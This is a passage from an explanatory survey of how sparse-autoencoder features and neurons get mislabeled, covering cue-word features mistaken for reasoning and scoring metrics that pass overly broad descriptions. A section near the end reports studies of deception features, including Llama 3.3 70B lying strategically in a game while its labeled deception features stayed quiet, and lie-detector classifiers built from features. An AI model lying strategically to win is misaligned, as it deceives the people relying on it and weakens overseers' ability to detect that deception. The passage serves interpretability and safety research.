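If all the exemplars come from one kind of text, the labeler may not notice that the feature depends on it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with single neurons before SAEs came into use. They studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an older language model that reads a whole sentence at once. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four corpora.

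Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three corpora, but the meaning was different each time. On the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A labeler who saw only one of these corpora could have written a confident description that failed on the other two.

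The neuron wasn't unusual, since neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed such a change, but only 1.9 percent did in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some neurons do have a stable link to a word, but most of the links depend on the corpus.

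People also found patterns where there was little reason to expect any. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had been chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons and in 27 of the 33 sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Of the 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences, both found a pattern in 4, and only one annotator did in another 11. Some annotators reported patterns much more readily than others. A shared pattern in a feature's exemplars is therefore weak evidence that the feature represents that pattern.

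Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several corpora. Similarly, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) checked that each neuron's exemplars came from at least two of the datasets in the Pile. It also studied neurons that promote a particular next token, which are more likely to behave the same way everywhere. But it notes that the illusion could remain if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text, because the top exemplars might then all come from that kind of text.

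SAE features have this problem too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features in Gemma 2 that show whether a question is answerable, and found that how well they worked on new sets of questions varied widely. A description like "unanswerable questions" could therefore be accurate for the questions a labeler saw and fail on others, even if every exemplar included the complete question.

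## Descriptions that name an activity when the feature detects its typical words

Some language models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. When a model rechecks a step in its trace, it often starts with "wait". This makes "wait" a cue word, meaning one that reliably accompanies an activity without being that activity. Suppose a feature is active on "wait" in any text, but its exemplars all come from reasoning traces. A labeler would probably describe it as "reconsidering an earlier step". That description fits every exemplar, but the feature would also be active on "Wait for me at the station", and inactive when the model rechecks a step without using the word.

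This mistake is the opposite of a literal reading, because the labeler describes a context even though the feature responds only to words typical of it. Anyone who trusts the description may mistake a word detector for the place where a model reasons.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, in which Ma, Liang and colleagues tested features that seemed to represent reasoning in six models. They concluded that none of the features they examined in full reliably represented reasoning.

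### How researchers find candidate features

Researchers often look for reasoning features by running reasoning traces and other text through a model and keeping the features that are more active on the traces. Ma and colleagues took traces from two collections, one with 1,000 difficult math problems and one with about 6,000 questions on many subjects, and took the other text from the Pile. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each text.

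They ranked the features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

d = (average on traces − average on other text) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much the activation varies within the two groups. If a feature averages 6 on traces and 2 on other text, and s is 5, then d is 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The candidates were the 100 features with the highest d for each combination of model, layer and collection. In the main experiments, on two Gemma 3 models and a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04.

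So the candidates distinguished traces from other text, but the contrast can't show why. Traces contain more reasoning than web pages do, but also more phrases like "let's break down" and "I need to", so a feature that detects any of these phrases would also get a high d. The candidates also depended heavily on the collection. In the Gemma 3 models, the lists of 100 from the two collections had only 11 to 32 features in common. That is more than the fewer than one expected by chance, but a general reasoning feature should appear on both lists.

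### Why a sparsity penalty might favor cue words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. They describe the model's internal state during reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents the cue, which is the same in every trace, and a is its strength. The random vector g represents what varies between traces, such as phrasing and how the writer divides the problem into steps. It spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, v₂ to v_k, and its squared length is 1 on average, so b sets the strength of the varying part. All k directions are at right angles to each other.

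An ideal SAE that already has these k directions then chooses one activation z for each, so as to make this sum as small as possible:

‖h − (z₁v₁ + … + z_k v_k)‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_k|)

Because the directions are at right angles, each activation can be worked out separately. The best choice is the amount of h along that direction, moved toward zero by λ/2, or exactly zero if the amount is smaller than λ/2. The cue therefore keeps a strength of a − λ/2, provided a is larger than λ/2. The varied part has the same total strength however many directions it covers, so the more directions there are, the less lies along each one and the more of them the penalty sets to zero. The theorem limits how much survives on average:

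E(z₂² + … + z_k²) ≤ b² · 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

E is the average over traces, and φ(u) = e^(−u²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at u. For example, if a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue keeps three quarters of its strength, or 56 percent of its squared length. The table shows how much the varied part keeps. The last column uses an exact formula from the proof.

| Directions in the varied part | Upper limit from the theorem | Squared length actually kept |
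|---|---|---|
| 4 | none (above 100%) | 42% |
| 25 | 29% | 8% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.2% |

This result assumes that only the cue has a stable direction. If reasoning also had a direction that recurred in every trace, the same calculation would preserve it just as well as the cue's. The theorem therefore shows what happens if reasoning varies widely, without showing that it does. It also takes the directions as given, whereas a real SAE learns them and could learn one for a common kind of reasoning step.

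The theorem's penalty matches the one used in the DeepSeek model's SAE, but not the one in the Gemma 3 SAEs, which counts active features. A second theorem sets a looser limit for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations. With 50 activations and an internal state of 4,096 numbers, up to 24 percent of the varied part could remain even if that part covered every direction except the cue's. Ma and colleagues present the theory only as motivation for their experiments.

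### Adding cue words to ordinary text

If a feature represents reasoning, a few words typical of reasoning shouldn't activate it in a text without reasoning. To test this, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each candidate most strongly in the traces and inserted some of them into ordinary 64-token texts, usually three at a time. They tried eight methods, including putting the tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, and inserting phrases of two or three tokens. They calculated d between 500 altered and 500 unaltered texts, and classified each feature by its largest d across the methods.

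| Effect of the inserted words | d | Share of candidates in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 23–66% |
| Medium or large | 0.5 or more | 29–75% |
| Small, medium or large | 0.2 or more | 45–90% |

The study's headline figure is the last one, 45 to 90 percent. The study reports this range for 22 configurations, but it comes from the 14 main ones. Including the other eight, which cover three more models and two other ways of ranking features, widens the range to 43 to 96 percent. The results vary greatly by model. In the two Gemma 2 models, only 1 to 8 percent of candidates showed a large effect.

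A small effect is weak evidence that a feature detects particular words. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that a random altered text activated the feature more than a random unaltered one 56 percent of the time, instead of the 50 percent expected if the words had no effect. The candidates' average d between traces and other text was at least 0.68 in the main experiments, so a small effect usually leaves most of that difference unexplained. Large effects are much more convincing because a few words then make about as much difference as a whole passage of reasoning.

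Averages can also exaggerate the effect. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, inserting words raised the candidate features' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning traces, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 on traces, so a few very active features probably account for much of the change in the average.

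The experiment also lacks a comparison with texts that received three unrelated tokens. In that same layer, placing the tokens at the start was the most effective method for about 70 percent of features. Some features might react to any stray words at the start, and the comparison would have shown how many do.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

The remaining candidates, on which inserted words had a negligible effect, went through a second test. Ma and colleagues sampled up to 20 of them per configuration, 248 in total in the main experiments, and had the language model Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples:

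1. Gemini reads a feature's strongest tokens and some of its exemplars, and proposes a pattern that the feature might detect.
2. It writes five texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases that keep the reasoning of the exemplars but change the wording.
3. The researchers measure the feature's activation on each. If its highest activation on the original traces was 100, a text without reasoning counts as a counterexample above 50, and a paraphrase counts below 5.
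4. The process repeats for up to ten rounds, or until there are three counterexamples of each kind. Gemini then gives a verdict.

To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a feature had to be reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text, stay inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and stay active on reworded reasoning. None of the 248 features met all three conditions, nor did any of the 117 features from the three additional models. Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of the 248 verdicts, and 7 of the other 12 concerned the DeepSeek model, the only one of the three main models built specifically to write long reasoning traces.

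The exemplars for feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B come from simple arithmetic problems about marbles, cookies and stamps, so a labeler could reasonably describe it as "working out how to solve a word problem". Gemini described it as detecting the "I" in "First, I need to". In the test, the feature was just as active on "First, I need to wipe the table", but nearly inactive on a solution that began "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally".

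Feature 444 in the same layer seems to respond to abstract nouns such as "process", "topic" and "sentence". It was strongly active on a text about an editor circling a sentence in red, and nearly inactive on an explanation of how to subtract 27 from 100 by borrowing. The description "breaking a problem into steps" would fit its exemplars but give the wrong prediction for both texts.

Gemini usually found counterexamples quickly. Among the 153 features for which the study gives the number of rounds, the search ended after one round for 31 percent and within two rounds for 75 percent. The search could end after one round only if at least three of the five texts of each kind succeeded, so the counterexamples for those features were not rare accidents.

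But the criterion is strict. Suppose a feature responded wrongly to 10 percent of the texts Gemini wrote. In ten rounds Gemini would write 50 texts of each kind, and the probability of at least three failures among 50 is 89 percent. The search could therefore reject a feature that responds correctly nine times out of ten. A rejection shows that a description has exceptions, but doesn't measure how often the description would be wrong on ordinary text.

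### Is the definition of a reasoning feature too strict?

Some of the counterexamples seem to contain reasoning. In a text that activated feature 14872, someone assembling a bookshelf works out which board goes at the bottom by looking for the holes near its edge. In another, which activated feature 4510, someone hiding from guards plans how to reach a ventilation shaft. The study classifies both texts as non-reasoning, but a feature for planning should be active on them, so they don't show that the features detect only words. "Reasoning" would still be too broad a description.

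Some paraphrases have the opposite problem, because they remove the reasoning. In one exemplar for feature 491, the writer decides which aspects of AI ethics to consider and where to begin. The paraphrase states only that ethical risks are greatest during data collection. It keeps the subject but drops the planning, so even a feature that detected planning perfectly should be inactive on it. The paraphrases for feature 4010 are fairer, since all three still solve the problem. Gemini wrote the texts and gave the verdicts, and the study describes no separate check of whether each text contained reasoning.

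The study also lacks a positive control. Ma and colleagues could have run the same search on a feature that everyone agrees responds to a context, such as one for French text. If Gemini had also found three counterexamples of each kind for that feature, the failure of all 248 candidates would mean much less.

The length of the texts probably affected which features became candidates. In the first 64 tokens of a trace, the writer restates the question and makes a plan, but usually doesn't reconsider an answer. That would explain why so many of the patterns in the appendix are openings such as "First, I need to", while "wait", the study's main illustration, isn't among them.

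### Could a reasoning feature also respond to "wait"?

The word "Wait" can be good evidence of what a model is doing. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the provisional answers that models propose partway through a trace with their final answers. In every model studied, a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" followed at least 50 percent of the provisional answers and about 2 percent or fewer of the final ones. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) measures backtracking by the share of words in a trace that are "wait" or "hmm", and reports that this measure agrees acceptably with the judgments of people and GPT-4o.

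A feature that estimates whether the model is about to change course would therefore likely respond to "wait", even in the middle of a recipe. The insertion test would classify it as driven by words. To distinguish it from a word feature, researchers would have to remove the word and keep the activity, as in "That can't be right, because the total has to be even". This sentence should activate a feature for changing course but not a feature for "wait".

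The paraphrase test checks whether the words are necessary to activate a feature, but Ma and colleagues applied it only to features that had passed the insertion test. The 45 to 90 percent of features that inserted words activated had failed that test, so the results show that words can activate these features, but not that the words are necessary.

But the link between "wait" and reconsidering doesn't show which internal state produces the word. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* describes one direction for the model's confidence and another for its commitment to an answer. Changing the internal state along the confidence direction changed the probability of a backtracking word, even though the two directions were almost at right angles. A feature that promotes "wait" could therefore be related to low confidence, a lack of commitment,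 or just the word itself.

### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, reported features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection in the same DeepSeek model. They started from words. By comparing the model family's traces with ordinary solutions to the same problems, they chose ten words that seemed to signal reasoning. They then scored every feature by how much of its activity fell near these words, from two tokens before to three tokens after:

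score = A × H^0.7 − B

A is the feature's share of all activation near the ten words, and B is its share elsewhere. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it is active near only one of them to 1 if it is equally active near all ten. If it is equally active near only two, H is 0.30, which multiplies A by 0.43.

This formula excludes features that detect a single word, but a feature that detects hedging words in general could still score well. Galichin and colleagues examined the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 whose activity matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection. However, the examples all came from reasoning traces, where the words and the activities occur together.

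Their best evidence against simple word features comes from training an SAE in stages. They first trained it on Llama 3.1 8B, the model from which the DeepSeek model was made, then adapted it to the DeepSeek model and to reasoning data, and looked for matching features at each stage.

| SAE adapted to | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 0% |
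| Original model, reasoning data | 4% |
| Reasoning model and reasoning data | 51–60% |

The original Llama model must already have been able to represent common words like "perhaps". If the 46 features detected such words in any text, more of them should have been present from the start. But a feature for "perhaps" as reasoning models use it, or for the writing style of traces, could be new. The matching method also missed 40 to 49 percent of the features even in the final stage, so some of the zeros may be misses.

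Galichin and colleagues also found that raising some of these features made traces longer and answers more accurate. In a small steering check by Ma and colleagues, raising three candidate features in Gemma 3 12B never improved accuracy on either of two tests. They describe the effects as minimal changes or degradations, although raising one feature reduced accuracy on science questions from 37.9 to 13.6 percent. The two experiments used different models and features, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

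Ma and colleagues used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. Inserted words had at least a small effect on 77 percent of its candidate features from the math traces and 59 percent of those from the general traces. Ma and colleagues examined 40 other candidates from this SAE, and none passed the search for counterexamples. But they chose candidates by Cohen's d and don't report results for the 46 features. Nobody seems to have run the insertion and paraphrase tests on those features specifically.

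Ma and colleagues also cite Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, as an example of the contrastive method. That work doesn't use SAE features, so the criticism applies only indirectly. GPT-4o marked passages in which a model backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. For each behavior, Venhoff and colleagues computed a direction by averaging the model's internal state over up to ten tokens of each passage, starting just before it, and subtracting the average over all text.

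If many of the backtracking passages begin with "wait", the backtracking direction will partly represent that word. Venhoff and colleagues tried to limit the problem by avoiding early layers, where the directions closely resembled those of individual tokens. This makes it less likely that the direction represents only the word, but they didn't compare backtracking passages that contain the usual words with ones that don't.

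None of these researchers reply to the criticism in their papers. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also starts by selecting features that promote keywords, which eliminates more than 99 percent of features. It then ranks the rest by how well they control the model's reasoning strategy. That ranking may be enough for someone who wants to influence reasoning, but it doesn't show that "reasoning strategy" correctly describes when the features are active.

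### Reasoning spread over several features

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to descriptions of single features. Their results would also fit a model in which many features each represent a small part of reasoning and none represents reasoning as a whole. Checking a calculation, for example, might need one feature for numbers, one for a proposed result and one for doubt. Each would also be active in other contexts and so fail the test, but together they might identify checking quite well.

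Some experiments with groups of features support this possibility. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied a small set of features from a run where a model reasoned step by step into one where it answered directly, and the answer became more probable. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that written reasoning relies on a few strongly active features closely tied to syntax and on fragile coordination between features. The link to syntax agrees with the criticism of single features, but the need for coordination suggests that testing features one at a time could miss part of the process.

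In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues trained SAEs on the internal state averaged over each sentence, instead of the state at each token. They allowed each SAE only 5 to 50 features so that it would find broad types of reasoning step instead of details of wording. In a 20-token sentence, the state at "wait" makes up one twentieth of the average, although the states at later tokens may also carry traces of the word.

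For one model, 14 of the 15 descriptions matched a description written by a person, though both could be wrong in the same way. Venhoff and colleagues used these categories to guide a model without reasoning training, and choosing the category at random removed most of the benefit. The categories therefore contain useful information about which kind of step comes next, whether or not that information depends on particular words.

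Even features for larger units may not separate closely related activities. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) examines whole reasoning steps in a small DeepSeek model. GPT-5 sorted the steps into reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking (switching to a new approach) and everything else. Reflection and backtracking were clearly distinct from other steps but overlapped with each other. The overlap alone can't show whether they share a way of thinking or just a set of words.

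### Features described as "deception"

Labels for deception raise a similar problem. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B played a game in which lying about its faction could help it win. Features automatically labeled as related to deception were rarely active when models lied strategically. Turning such features down, including one labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", did not stop the lying. The paper suggests that the labels may be inaccurate, or that the SAE may not capture the mechanisms behind strategic lying.

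One possible explanation is that the exemplars were stories, role-play or discussions of lying, so the features would respond to text about deception, which a player who lies well avoids mentioning. But no published study seems to have confirmed this by examining the exemplars, so these features are not yet a second documented case of the cue-word mistake. The failed steering is weaker evidence than the low activity, because a feature can detect lying without causing it.

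*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) treats "deception- and roleplay-related" features as one group and changes them to see whether the same Llama model then claims to be conscious. Lying and playing a character both involve saying things that aren't true, but only lying is meant to mislead. If changing these features affects the answers, that result alone can't establish whether honesty or role-play is responsible. The study also tests the same changes on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions, to see whether they affect honesty beyond claims about consciousness.

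Other evidence suggests that features with these labels contain information about lying. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) selected 1,598 features whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" or "deceit", and trained a classifier on them. The classifier caught most lies while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of honest answers. Catching more than 99 percent of lies meant wrongly flagging over 10 percent of honest answers. The classifier learned from labeled examples how much weight to give each feature, so it could succeed even if many of the descriptions were wrong.

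*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares SAE features with the complete internal state of Gemma 2 27B and finds that they are about equally good for detecting deception. The SAE thus preserved the information without making it clearly easier to use. This is the expected result if information about lying is spread over many features and no single feature can be accurately labeled "deception".

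## Why standard scores let wrong descriptions pass

Most pipelines score their own descriptions, and researchers use the scores to discard bad descriptions and to compare SAEs. Mistakes about words and contexts can do harm because they often don't lead to low scores.

Standard scores detect low recall much better than low precision. A description has low recall if the feature is active on many texts that don't fit the description, and low precision if many texts fit the description but don't activate the feature. For example, "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall but poor precision as a description of a feature that responds only to "don't stop".

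### Three ways to score a description

In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions, p, and the real activations, a:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are averages, and the sums run over all tokens in all the snippets. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so the scorer only has to get the pattern right. The snippets are usually a mix of the feature's strongest examples and random text.

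In detection, the scorer reads whole, unmarked snippets and decides which of them activate the feature. In fuzzing, each snippet has some marked tokens, and the scorer decides whether the marks fit the description. Some of the marks are on active tokens and others are on inactive ones.

Both methods produce yes-or-no answers, which researchers often grade by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active cases accepted + share of inactive cases rejected)

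A scorer that always answers yes gets 0.5, the same as one that guesses. Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when the groups differ in size. In EleutherAI's first detection tests, each feature had 50 active snippets and 20 inactive ones, so a scorer that always answered yes would have been right 71 percent of the time.

Detection and fuzzing are popular partly because they are cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

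They also suggest comparing detection with fuzzing to find descriptions that name a token but omit its context. Take a feature that is active on "the" only in mathematical text. The description "the word the" should do well in fuzzing, where the scorer only has to recognize the marked word. It should do badly in detection, because most inactive snippets also contain "the" and the scorer will wrongly accept them. The comparison works only for common words. If the word is rare, few random snippets contain it, so the description can do well in detection too.

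### The "don't stop" neuron

In OpenAI's 2023 project, one neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" got a high simulation score.

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 snippets, of which 1,000 contain "stop", and a feature is active on 200 of those and nowhere else. The description "the word stop" fits all 200 active snippets, so its recall is 1. But it also fits 800 inactive ones, so its precision is 200/1,000, or 0.2.

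If the inactive snippets for the test come at random from the corpus, only 800 in 99,800 contain "stop". The scorer wrongly accepts those and rejects the rest:

½ × (1 + 99,000/99,800) = 0.996

If every inactive snippet in the test contains "stop", the scorer accepts them all:

½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5

The same description therefore looks nearly perfect or no better than guessing, depending on which inactive snippets the researchers chose. Real tests also use small samples. With 100 random inactive snippets, the number in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, there is a 45 percent chance that none contains "stop", which would give the description a perfect score. With 20 snippets, EleutherAI's number, the chance is 85 percent.

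Fuzzing is no better at catching this mistake. EleutherAI produced its wrongly marked cases by taking snippets that activated the feature and marking random inactive tokens in them. For the "don't stop" feature, the correct marks would be on "stop" and nearly all the wrong ones on other words, so a scorer could tell them apart without knowing that "don't" matters.

A description that is too narrow gets a lower score. Suppose "stop after don't" fits 150 of the 200 active snippets and no inactive ones. The table compares the two descriptions, treating each snippet as simply active or inactive. F1 is a measure that is high only if both precision and recall are high:

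F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Measure | "The word stop" | "Stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy, random inactive snippets | 0.996 | 0.875 |
| Balanced accuracy, all inactive snippets contain "stop" | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| F1, whole corpus | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Correlation, whole corpus | 0.45 | 0.87 |

When the inactive snippets are chosen at random, the broad description gets the higher balanced accuracy, even though four in five of the snippets that description fits are inactive. A pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring description would therefore keep the wrong one.

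The problem gets worse for rarer features. Paulo and colleagues say that each SAE feature is active in under 0.01 percent of the relevant contexts. If a feature were active on 0.01 percent of snippets, and its description fitted all of those and 0.8 percent of the others, balanced accuracy would still be 0.996, but precision would be about 1 percent. Larger SAEs tend to have rarer and more specific features, so a good score is weaker evidence that a description of one of their features is correct.

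### Measures that penalize a broad description

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 measures that researchers have used or could use to score how well a description fits a neuron. One example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. "Animal" matches "pet" on recall, because both fit every picture that activates the neuron. "Dog" matches "pet" on precision, because every picture of a dog activates the neuron. Dividing the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

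They turned this idea into two tests. One makes a correct description too specific by deleting half its labels at random, and the other makes it too general by adding labels. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five did: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, and the measure from the pet example.

Correlation passed on a full set of inputs but failed on the usual mixture of strongest exemplars and random text. In the "stop" example, the broad description's correlation is 0.45 over the whole corpus. A mixture of five strong exemplars and five random snippets would almost never include an inactive "stop", so the correlation would be close to 1. The OpenAI project used this kind of sample, as did the Anthropic teams that first scored SAE features.

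Using human raters doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that if raters see only strongly activating examples, their approval measures recall alone. Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted particular snippets, and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the human ratings, but a rater who sees "stop" marked in every snippet would probably also approve of the description "the word stop".

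A stricter standard requires a neuron to be active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied this standard to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons from the OpenAI project and found high error rates even among descriptions with the most confident scores.

### Mistakes that the corpus can't reveal

Even F1 counts only the mistakes that occur in the test texts. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the corpus follows "Hello", the labeler will probably omit "Hello" from the description. The description will then get a perfect score, because the scorer's texts come from the same corpus.

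Dugan and colleagues wanted to build detectors of AI-written text that people can inspect. A student accused of handing in an AI-written essay could see which features counted against it. The detector uses only features whose descriptions score above a threshold, such as 0.7. To calculate the score, the researchers have a language model read the description and sort 50 documents into levels of activation, then correlate its ranking with the real one.

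The researchers also checked some descriptions informally. They used language models to turn each description into a regular expression, a search pattern that a program can match exactly, and compared the matches with the feature's activity. About half the descriptions were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 99.5 out of 100. The rest were too broad to varying degrees.

This is some of the most direct evidence of how common the problem is, but Dugan and colleagues don't say how many features they checked or how broad the failures were. The method also suits some descriptions better than others, because a pattern for a polite refusal is much harder to write than one for the word "thorough". A clumsy pattern could make a good description look too broad.

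One feature in their detectors for AI-written peer reviews is described as "seem" or "seems" when it expresses an opinion about a paper or argument, and this description scores 0.87. But nearly every "seem" in a peer review expresses such an opinion, so a feature that responds to "seem" in any text would be active on much the same words. The score therefore supports the part of the description about the word, but is almost no evidence for the part about opinions. The description could be too narrow for other kinds of text, and testing on peer reviews alone would not reveal this.

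### Rewriting part of a model from its descriptions

If descriptions were accurate enough, they could replace the features they describe. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this with one layer of Pythia-160M in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They first trained a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the layer's activations. It had 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token.

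The experiment then had four steps:

1. The standard pipeline wrote a description of every feature.
2. For each feature, Llama 3 8B read the description and a piece of text, and predicted how active the feature was on the last token.
3. The researchers adjusted the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it really is.
4. They put the adjusted predictions into Pythia in place of the real activations and measured how well it predicted the next token.

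With all the features replaced, Pythia did about as badly as when the researchers set the transcoder's output to zero, so the descriptions contributed almost nothing useful. An SAE gave similar results. Without the adjustment in step 3, Pythia did about as badly as a model that had barely been trained.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to false positives. Llama's specificity, the share of inactive features it correctly predicted to be inactive, was only about 80 percent. With 32,768 features, that means roughly 6,500 false activations per token. Even a specificity of 99 percent would produce more than 320, ten times the number of features that are actually active. If Llama had found all 32 active features at the measured specificity, its precision would have been only about 0.5 percent, but its balanced accuracy would still have been high, at 0.9.

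The adjustment removed many of the false activations, but also many of the correct ones. Llama 3 8B is a small model, and before the adjustment it greatly overestimated how often features were strongly active. Some of the errors may therefore come from the scorer applying good descriptions too freely, while others may come from descriptions that are too vague. The experiment can't distinguish these causes, but both create the same problem for anyone who uses a description to predict a feature.

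### High scores without the description

A scorer can also do well for reasons unrelated to the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. Each run has about 20 active snippets and 5 inactive ones. The active snippets are 17 tokens long, and in 91 percent of them the strongest activation is on the ninth token, the middle one.

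This makes it possible to simply answer yes if the ninth token is marked. That rule uses neither the description nor the words in the snippet, but it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models used as scorers.

Neuronpedia stored the scorers' answers but not which tokens they saw marked, so Chen had to rebuild the marks from the pipeline's code and infer which version of it had run. An error in this reconstruction would affect where the marks fall in the inactive snippets. If those positions were random, the rule would reach 0.880 and beat the language models in only about half the runs.

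A second rule avoids most of this uncertainty because it only counts the marks and doesn't depend on their positions. Inactive snippets had more marks than active ones, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9, and the rule scored 0.969.

Other pipelines have similar shortcuts. The current version of EleutherAI's software always marks the same position in inactive snippets, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978 on test items that Chen built with the software. The software also included 10 snippets that the labeler had already seen among the 50 active test snippets. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, shows its snippets without marks, so rules based on marks can't be applied to it.

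None of this proves that the language models used the shortcuts. To find out, Chen looked at the few cases where the center rule gives the wrong answer. Each of three scorers had 16 such cases and got 14 or 15 of them right, so they apparently weren't following that rule. Whether they used the number of marks is less clear, because they tended to do better on features where counting marks also worked better.

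Simulation has a different shortcut. OpenAI's published test set lists each neuron's five strongest snippets first. On a sample of 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five snippets and nowhere else scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so it can't have used this rule. But the result shows how much of the score depends on choosing the right snippets and not the right tokens. Chen separates the two parts with this formula:

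r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

The first term measures how well the scorer predicts which tokens within a snippet are active, and r_w is the correlation between predicted and real activations within snippets. The second measures how well it predicts which snippets are more active on average, and r_b is the correlation between the predicted and real snippet averages. The value η² is the share of the variation in real activations that comes from differences between snippets, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

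A scorer given only each snippet's average activation would score η, which averaged 0.288 for the 400 neurons. So a description that names a topic can score well by identifying the right snippets, even if the feature responds to one word that is common in texts on that topic. Reporting r_w separately would show whether the description also predicts which tokens activate the feature.

### High scores for random networks

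A randomly initialized language model has learned nothing, so it shouldn't have features for refusals or reasoning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random parameters. They described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

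Their measure was the AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random active case above a random inactive one, which is 0.5 by chance. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

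Heap and colleagues also tested a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it occurred, and scores were close to chance. But a random network gives "stop" the same starting vector every time, and later layers preserve some of that regularity. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "stop" even if the network has learned nothing about how people use the word.

To test this explanation, they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. Features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the scores didn't reflect the difference.

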